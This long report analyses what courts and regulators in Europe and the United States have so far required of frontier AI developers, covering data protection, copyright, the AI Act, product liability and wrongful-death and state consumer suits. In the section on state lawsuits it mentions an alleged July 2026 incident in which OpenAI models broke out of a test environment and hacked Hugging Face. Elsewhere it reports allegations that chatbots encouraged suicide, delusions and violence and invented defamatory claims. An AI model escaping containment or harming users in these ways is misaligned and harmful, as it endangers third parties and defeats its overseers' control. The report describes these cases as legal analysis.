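The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the governments only after that. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. According to the scores in noyb's *Ranking*, the centre-right European People's Party wants to loosen the rules most, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly want to protect or strengthen them. The scores reflect noyb's view of what is good for privacy, but they suggest that the AI article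 could still change.

### Was gradual case law better than a vague statute?

Defenders of the Court can reply that judges did not create the uncertainty. Legislators wrote "identifiable" without saying by whom, and without *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB* each country's regulators and courts would have had to guess. On personal data, the defenders are mostly right. The two rulings came nine years apart, but the Court did not reverse itself, and companies now know considerably more than they could have learned from the statute alone.

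It works less well for data retention. After 2014 no EU statute required or defined the storage of these records. There was only an exception in an older privacy directive for measures that were "necessary, appropriate and proportionate". The judges had to derive most of the retention rules from that phrase and the Charter, one dispute at a time. After each ruling, governments had a new exception to test. Legislators could have set the permitted purposes, data types and storage periods together, but they had done roughly that in 2006 and the result breached the Charter.

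Legislators can also give people who relied on the old rules time to adapt to a new statute. Companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR. When the Court of Justice interprets a law, it normally decides what the law has meant from the beginning, and it rarely limits a ruling to the future. A company can therefore discover that it has been breaking the law for years, even if its regulator or a lower court had approved what it was doing.

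On the other hand, legislation is not very predictable while it is being negotiated. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the AI article was included, removed and then restored, while the case law on legitimate interests hardly changed. Regulators have already accepted that AI training can be a legitimate interest, and legislators may well settle the question if they adopt the article. Judges would still have to decide what counts as processing "in the context of AI".

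For a private company, the strictest plausible reading of the case law was usually the safest. Treating coded data as personal might have been unnecessary, but it would not have led to a fine. Telecoms companies were in a worse position, since national law required them to store data that the Court said they should not store. An AI developer can normally choose the cautious reading, but it may have to give up useful training data while less careful competitors use it and wait to see whether anyone sues.

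## What have European courts required of AI developers so far?

European courts have not yet imposed a lasting duty on any frontier AI developer in the leading cases about generative AI. Meta defeated a consumer association, OpenAI had an Italian fine annulled, and the most demanding orders, from a court in Munich, are not final. These cases all concern developers' use of personal data or copyrighted works. Nobody seems to have asked a European court whether a frontier model was safe enough to release, mainly because few people have a right to do so.

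### Personal data: regulators changed more than judges did

Meta planned to start training its AI models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. noyb complained to eleven national authorities, and Meta paused at the Irish authority's request. Over the following year, Meta worked with regulators, further developed its users' right to object and added technical measures to de-identify the data, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). In April 2025, Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May.

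On 12 May, a consumer association from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction. It argued that Meta's training breached the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data. The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training and that users could protect themselves by objecting or making their posts private. It also found that the Digital Markets Act did not restrict putting data from both services into one training set, because Meta did not link the records of individual users.

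The court's reasoning is generous to developers, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers it important for any company that wants to train AI on user or customer data. Heise's *Cologne ruling* reports that Meta may even use sensitive information, such as health data, that users have shared on its networks, and that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable". But other courts are free to disagree. The judges had eleven days and were deciding only on an urgent injunction. They did not refer any questions to the Court of Justice, which in 2023 had been much stricter about Meta's use of legitimate interests for personalised advertising.

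The lawsuit did not change Meta's models, but the complaints and the regulators had already delayed the training by about a year and improved the conditions for users.

A regulator also obtained the clearest change to a model's training data. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin for an urgent order to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts from the previous three months, and in September it made that commitment permanent. That ended the case, so the High Court never decided whether the training was lawful and set no precedent for other developers.

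At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to training and an age check for new users. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists the violations the Garante alleged. The most important for other developers was that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before it began training. The others concerned the privacy policy, age checks, an unreported data breach and an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier.

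OpenAI challenged the decision, and the Rome court suspended it in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI also avoided having to run a media campaign about how it trains its models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The court's reasoning depends almost entirely on one procedural point that matters for cross-border cases, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Developers can therefore learn little from it about what counts as a legal basis for training. The emergency order of 2023, which took weeks, affected the release of ChatGPT far more than the fine did.

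noyb has taken a different approach with OpenAI, using the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. In April 2024 it complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the error. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had invented a story that he had murdered two of his sons, and had mixed it with true details about his family and home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once OpenAI had connected it to web search, but noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision. They could matter more than the training cases, because a duty to correct what a model contains about one person would be very hard to meet without retraining it. An authority could also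 decide that blocking the output is enough.

### Song lyrics inside a model

Copyright claimants have won stronger orders. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word. The ruling of 11 November 2025 covers only nine songs, but the European Audiovisual Observatory considers it a strong signal.

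The judges held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o themselves contained the lyrics, and that this was legally a reproduction. They found it irrelevant that OpenAI stored the lyrics only as probability values, because anyone could get them back out, as the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains. OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for analysis unless the owner has opted out. The judges replied that the exception covers copies made for analysis, and that lyrics stored in a finished model do not serve that purpose.

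The Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI must also disclose how it used the lyrics and what it earned, and pay damages that a court will set later. The judges recognised that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a model, but left it to OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Doing so may require output filters, licences or retraining of future versions, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Filters would be by far the cheapest, but they would not remove the copy that the judges found inside the model. Because the storage order is limited to Germany, OpenAI might comply with it by running the models elsewhere.

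OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the case is pending before Munich's Higher Regional Court. Both sides had suggested referring questions to the Court of Justice, but the first-instance judges declined. There is no public sign that OpenAI has retrained or withdrawn a model because of the ruling.

GEMA won again before the same chamber on 31 July 2026, against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. Suno is not a frontier AI developer, but these orders are more directly about building and releasing a model. PPC Land reports that the judges ordered Suno to stop copying six works for training in the United States, storing them in the model and offering that model in Germany. They applied American copyright law to the training and found that it was not fair use. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls this the first European ruling to impose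 liability for training done entirely outside the EU. If the ruling stands, a company could not avoid European copyright claims by training elsewhere. The judges also held that complying with the EU's AI Act is no defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

This judgment is not final either, and Suno was considering an appeal, according to JUVE Patent. After Warner Music sued it, Suno had already agreed at the end of 2025 to license Warner's catalogue for its new models. GEMA argues in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that developers need a licence and must pay creators appropriately. A claimant with that aim is likely to accept a good licensing deal, even one that ends the case before a higher court can rule.

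German courts disagree about the exception for text and data mining. In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a dataset for AI training. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* describes how he lost twice. The Hamburg and Munich rulings are compatible in principle, since LAION compiled a dataset, while the OpenAI models in the Munich case reproduced whole lyrics. But a developer that both copies works and trains a model on them needs to know which ruling applies, and only the Court of Justice can settle that for the whole EU.

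### The first generative AI case in Luxembourg

The Court of Justice's first chance to do so is a case brought by Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs ad-funded news websites. One of them reported in July 2023 that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini added a 25-metre pool and the worries of unnamed critics, neither of which the article had mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company sued Google over both Gemini's training and its answers, under an EU right that protects press publishers against the online use of their articles.

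According to Digital Policy Alert, a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court held a hearing in March 2026. The Advocate General gave his advice on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The judges are still deliberating and have not announced a date for the judgment.

He advised the judges not to answer the two questions on training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of them anyway. He still gave a partly provisional opinion that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. He would apply two limits, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs.

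The Advocate General was stricter about Gemini's answers. Gemini retrieves current web pages and uses them to write a reply. He thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Google would be responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Rijo points out that Like Company would probably still lose, because its only example does not seem to meet this test.

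If the EU judges agree with their adviser, everyone who offers such a chatbot in the EU will have to control what it retrieves and how closely it paraphrases, but could keep the same underlying model. According to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns* (2026), a ruling against Google could force it to pay publishers. If the EU judges also adopt the adviser's view on training, OpenAI will have a better argument in Munich. However, he was considering training in general, while the Munich judges objected to lyrics that remained in the finished model.

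A dispute over one inaccurate summary is a weak basis for rules that would bind the whole industry. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market assumptions in the Opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. The Advocate General declines to make training part of the case because evidence on it is missing, but the judges would still be setting a test for chatbot answers from a single example.

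He also warned that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences. Neither copyright nor data protection law gives anyone a reason to ask a judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Who can enforce the AI Act's safety duties?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

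Only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can supervise and enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

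The AI Act gives people affected by a model much weaker rights than the GDPR does. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account, and these authorities do not supervise the models themselves. The Act gives complainants no right to a decision they could challenge in court, so the route most of the data protection cases took is largely unavailable.

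Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a "downstream provider", meaning a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model, can complain to the AI Office about the model's developer, giving reasons and describing the facts. These companies may know a lot about a model's faults, but they depend on the developer for access and would risk a business relationship by complaining. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office an alert about a model. The Commission doesn't have to act on either a complaint or an alert. In competition law, a complainant can challenge the Commission's refusal to investigate. It is uncertain whether a downstream provider could do the same, because the AI Act gives it fewer procedural rights.

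Article 110 offers outsiders more, because it adds the AI Act to the list of laws that qualified entities such as noyb can enforce through representative actions. These entities could ask a national court for an injunction without proving that anyone had suffered a loss, provided that the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. A developer would certainly argue that the Commission's exclusive power prevents national courts from enforcing the duties on general-purpose models. The consumer group could answer that Article 110 covers the whole Act, with no exception for those duties. Both readings are plausible, and a national judge would probably have to refer the question to the Court of Justice. A campaign group might use this route to get a ruling on what adequate risk reduction means, even if the Commission did nothing.

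### How judges might define "systemic risk"

A dispute between the Commission and a developer is more likely to come first. The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves much open to argument. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

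The developer of a model that passes the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects this argument, or designates a model below the threshold, it adopts a decision addressed to the developer. This gives the developer the standing that Digital Rights Ireland lacked, and it has just over two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision. It could also challenge a fine or a binding order there. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The developer normally has to comply while the case is pending unless the court grants interim measures.

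No such case seems to exist yet. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it does not appear to have published a contested designation. A dispute is also not inevitable. Many leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model, it can also negotiate commitments with the developer and make them binding, which would end the matter without a ruling.

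Earlier cases on large platforms suggest how the General Court would approach a challenge. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, because legislators assumed that platforms of that size pose risks to society. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designation as such platforms. The General Court dismissed both cases in 2025, and in Amazon's it accepted that legislators could treat size as a sign of risk. The court took more than two years to decide Zalando's case. It rejected a challenge under the Digital Markets Act by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in eight months because it used a faster procedure.

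A developer that attacked the computing threshold as a crude measure would probably lose for similar reasons. It would have a better chance if it argued from evidence about its own model, which the AI Act expressly allows. Even then, judges usually leave complex technical assessments to the Commission and check whether it made an obvious error, gave proper reasons and followed the procedure. They have full power only over the size of a fine. The General Court would therefore be more likely to decide what counts as "significant impact" or how much evidence the Commission needs than to decide which test results make a model too dangerous. It would also hear mostly from a developer seeking fewer duties and the Commission defending its decision.

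### The liability law that the Commission dropped

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people harmed by AI sue for compensation under national law. A judge could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the company refused, the judge would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If a claimant proved such a breach, the judge could have presumed that it caused the AI system's harmful output, as long as this was reasonably likely.

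The directive would have made the AI Act's duties more useful to private claimants without creating new duties of care. Breaching a duty meant to prevent the harm in question could have triggered the presumption. The directive was designed mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so its value against the developer of a general-purpose model was always doubtful.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so later that year. Several governments and business groups had argued that the new product liability rules made a second law unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that companies and victims would now face different rules in each member state. He was right about negligence claims, which national law still governs. A German judgment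 on a developer's duty of care would not bind a French court, and the Court of Justice could not harmonise the two countries' rules unless EU law was also at issue.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. A developer whose model is a component in someone else's product can be liable too. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

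A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can go on learning after release, and any applicable safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Liability is strict, and manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise after release from their own updates or from their failure to supply a security update. This continuing responsibility is particularly relevant to AI companies that keep control of their models.

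The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the judge presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

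The presumption about safety requirements could bring the AI Act before ordinary civil courts. A claimant could argue that a developer breached a mandatory safety requirement by failing to evaluate or reduce a systemic risk. It is unclear whether the Act's duties on general-purpose models qualify as such requirements. A court that accepted the argument would have to decide what those duties required, and other developers could read its interpretation in the judgment.

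The directive has considerable limits. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of data that they did not use for work. A company whose business stops because of an AI-assisted cyberattack cannot claim, and neither can a person who suffers only discrimination or a loss of privacy. The preamble says that information is not a product. Developers may rely on this when a chatbot gives harmful advice, while claimants will reply that the defective product is the software that produced the advice. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Nobody can use the directive to stop a release before harm has occurred.

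Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025, but it is not yet clear how many countries will be on time. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and some claimants might have to sue the state for the delay.

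## What have lawsuits in the United States required of AI developers so far?

American courts have not yet told frontier AI developers how safe their models must be. Some developers have paid large settlements or changed their products while a case was pending. But nearly all the rulings are trial judges' decisions on motions, which don't bind other courts. No jury seems to have decided whether a frontier developer is liable for what its chatbot told someone.

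### What federal judges have written about

Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, looked for every federal court opinion in which AI was central to the dispute. They searched a government database up to April 2026, found 727 opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and removed 168 that were mainly about something else. They read small samples to build a set of topics, had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest into those topics, and checked 50 of its answers by hand.

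Of the 559 opinions that remained, 217 (39%) were about the use of AI in court proceedings, typically by someone who had filed a document written by a chatbot. Another 135 (24%) were about intellectual property and 86 (15%) about consumer protection, including investors' complaints that a company had exaggerated what its AI could do. Only 38 (7%) were mainly about negligence or other harmful conduct, and some of these had little to do with frontier models, such as one in which the plaintiffs objected that a railway had relied on AI to monitor its tracks. The remaining opinions were about data protection, discrimination and competition.

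Yu and colleagues then compared these topics with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26% of the recorded incidents but had no clear counterpart among the court topics. Intellectual property accounted for a quarter of the opinions but hardly any incidents. The researchers also found no cases on safety certification, which was on the scholar's list of AI policy problems they had started with. Their explanation is that people can sue only over harms that existing law recognises, and that negligence normally requires an injury that has already happened. Judges mostly applied old copyright, privacy and consumer law and did not make new rules for AI.

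The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. One person matched the two sets of categories by comparing their descriptions, and an accident that the database lists as a system failure could easily appear in court as a negligence claim. The study also leaves out state courts, where many of the suits over suicides are pending, and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. Its finding on the lack of certification cases is more convincing, because no general American statute requires developers to have their models certified.

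### What *Garcia* decided

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court. Character Technologies is much smaller than the frontier developers, but they would use the same defences.

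In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, without deciding whether the chatbot had caused the death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to apply it to the ideas in a book or a game. Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, rather than the content of its conversations. A developer could therefore be liable for leaving out a safeguard even if nobody could sue over the ideas its chatbot expressed, although a chatbot's design and content are hard to separate.

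The company also relied on the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive speech as well as the right to speak. Conway let the company invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that point that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech. She did not rule that chatbot output has no protection, and the company could have raised the argument again later.

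Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care in negligence because, on the facts alleged, they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component. This second ruling may matter most to frontier developers, since many other companies build products on their models.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, so the public does not know whether they include any promise about the product. The settlement also ended the chance of an appeal, so Conway's order remains one federal trial judge's view of Florida law.

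### *Raine* and the coordinated cases

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to kill himself and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Besides damages, they asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and regular independent audits. Such an injunction would be closer to safety regulation than anything an American court has yet imposed on an AI developer.

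OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. By then seven more suits were under way in California. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' breakdown of the eight cases. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and in four the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI was negligent because it had violated a statute.

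The lawyers for the seven later plaintiffs asked a judge to bring the eight cases together. They argued that the cases all concerned the same defendants and the same version of the same product. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, that version was GPT-4o. The alleged defects included a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, and a tendency to agree with whatever the user felt.

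OpenAI supported the request, and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026, the judge coordinated twelve cases as proceeding No. 5431, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He also halted all twelve until a new judge took over and barred further argument in the meantime about whether the claims were legally sufficient. The halt made OpenAI's pending motion to pause proceedings unnecessary. Ten days later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

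Coordinating the cases saves the parties from arguing every question twelve times, but it seems to have slowed the Raines' case. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) did not report until August that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. More families have sued since. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. There is no public sign of a trial date or of a ruling on whether their claims are legally sufficient.

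The coordinated proceeding is still the most likely source of a binding American rule on chatbot safety in the next few years. The coordination order assigns any appeal to one district of California's Court of Appeal, and a published opinion from that court would bind every trial court in California, where several frontier developers are based. For that to happen, the plaintiffs would have to lose on a question of law and appeal, or win and face an appeal. OpenAI could prevent either outcome by settling, but it would have to settle with a growing number of families who have different lawyers.

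State and federal courts may interpret the same chat logs and the same California law differently. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in 2025, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. The suit over her death is part of the coordinated state proceeding, and the suit over his is in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to wait for the state court, but he refused in April 2026 because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

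### Free speech, Section 230 and other defences

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why people rarely win lawsuits against social networks over users' posts. OpenAI invoked it in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the model composes the answer itself, though a developer can argue that the model only recombines other people's text.

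No appeals court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers. Judge Conway didn't rule on it in *Garcia* because the defendants had not raised it in their motions to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defense for chatbots, which slightly overstates how settled the law is.

California's cases on social media addiction give a better idea of what Schulman might do. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge overseeing them held that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the users' negligence claims. But she also held that social media platforms are not "products", the opposite of what Conway later decided about Character.AI. If Schulman follows the Los Angeles judge on this point, the families will lose their strict liability claims and will have to prove that OpenAI was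 careless, which would require a good deal of evidence about what its staff knew and tested before the release.

Developers can also deny owing any duty to the person who was hurt. A woman sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger than it would be against the Raines, because the victim was a stranger and another person's crime came between the chatbot and the injury.

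In May 2025 a Georgia judge gave OpenAI summary judgment in a defamation case over ChatGPT falsely telling a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it warned users that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and the journalist had not believed this one. In July 2026 Google failed to get a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), but that ruling only lets the case continue. If other judges follow the Georgia ruling, a clear warning may protect a developer from many such claims. That is a much lighter duty than ensuring the information itself is accurate, which noyb wants Europe's regulators to enforce.

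### States that sue over promises of safety

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, can sue without a bereaved family as plaintiff. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight sued separately, each in its own courts, but shared lawyers and used long identical passages. Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The claims in all these suits are still allegations.

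The eight states mainly argue that OpenAI deceived the public by presenting its products as safe. They point to its non-profit origins, its app's age rating of 12 or 13 and over, and a pledge, which they say it never fulfilled, to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They contrast these with examples of ChatGPT encouraging violence, suicide and delusions or giving dangerous medical advice. They also allege that whistleblowers had warned the company and that it kept releasing models without enough testing. In a second set of claims, they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

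Consumer protection statutes generally let a state attorney general seek penalties and an injunction for deception without proving that a misleading statement injured a particular person. The state can therefore avoid the hardest question in the Raines' case, whether ChatGPT caused the death. It can also challenge what a company says about risks that have not yet materialised. A developer that publishes a safety policy and quietly ignores it might be engaging in deception even if nothing has gone wrong.

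The weakness of a rule against false assurances is that a company can comply by promising less. If Iowa proves that OpenAI exaggerated its testing, OpenAI could test more, or it could delete the claim from its website, which would be much cheaper. Such a rule might also discourage developers from publishing safety commitments. However, a judge who found deception could also order changes to the product.

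Iowa has a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. All eight states cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. If a court upheld the Iowa count, OpenAI could not comply just by improving its wording, because the count concerns the testing itself. Among the pending American cases, this claim is the closest to the risks that frontier developers' own safety policies address. It is also the least tested legally, since consumer protection law was written for sellers and buyers, and Hugging Face was not a customer that OpenAI had misled.

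In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that, under the federal hacking statute, a person "accesses" a computer, not the AI agent, according to Techdirt. Judges will still have to decide which person that is when an agent does something that neither its user nor its developer asked for.

### What the social media cases add

The attorneys general are following a plan that worked against Meta. In November 2025, the Los Angeles judge again rejected the social media companies' Section 230 argument and sent three users' cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

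Neither jury ordered the companies to change anything. The verdicts were expensive mainly because thousands of similar claims were pending, and a company that loses the first two trials can use those verdicts to estimate what the rest will cost.

In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general over its treatment of young users. Unlike a damages verdict, a settlement of this kind can include a company's promise to redesign a product, and the states can go back to court if the company breaks it. But OpenAI is not a party to Meta's settlement, and chatbot makers do not yet face state laws like those that pushed smaller cigarette companies into the 1998 tobacco settlement.

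The comparison with social media is also encouraging for the families because their lawyers include the Social Media Victims Law Center, which has fought similar defences since 2021. In Galanter's terms, the families are one-time litigants who have hired a repeat player. However, the first social media verdicts came more than two years after the ruling that let the negligence claims continue, and the chatbot cases do not seem to have reached that stage.

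### Copyright and the cost of waiting

Copyright cases are the best ones for studying delay because they started earliest and their central question was obvious from the beginning. Developers copy enormous numbers of books and articles to train their models. This is legal in the United States if it is "fair use", which depends mainly on whether the copying serves a new purpose and how much it harms the market for the original.

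The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In October 2025 the judge overseeing that case and about a dozen related ones refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed the copyright in their books. He relied on two outputs about novels by George R.R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The parties have since asked him to decide on fair use without a trial. By 2 November 2026 he had issued two orders narrowing the claims but had not ruled on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works.

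The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that such delays help decide the outcome. In his view, judges could plausibly decide the fair use question either way, but while they wait for more evidence, companies invest more and more on the assumption that training is lawful. Eventually, he argues, a ruling against the companies would do so much economic damage that few judges would want to make it. In the first three months of 2026, the Times case went from docket entry 1,082 to entry 1,266, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to almost $20 billion.

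The largest payment so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, fits this account reasonably well. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Ten months later Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning books the company had bought, but that downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. He then let the case continue on behalf of a large class of authors. Facing damages that could have run to many billions of dollars, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). Anthropic paid for downloading pirated books, a practice it could give up without changing how it trains models.

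Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors who sued had produced too little evidence. He thought that training on books without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with competing works. He also rejected the argument that a ruling against developers would stop the technology, reasoning that if the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars, they would find a way to pay the authors.

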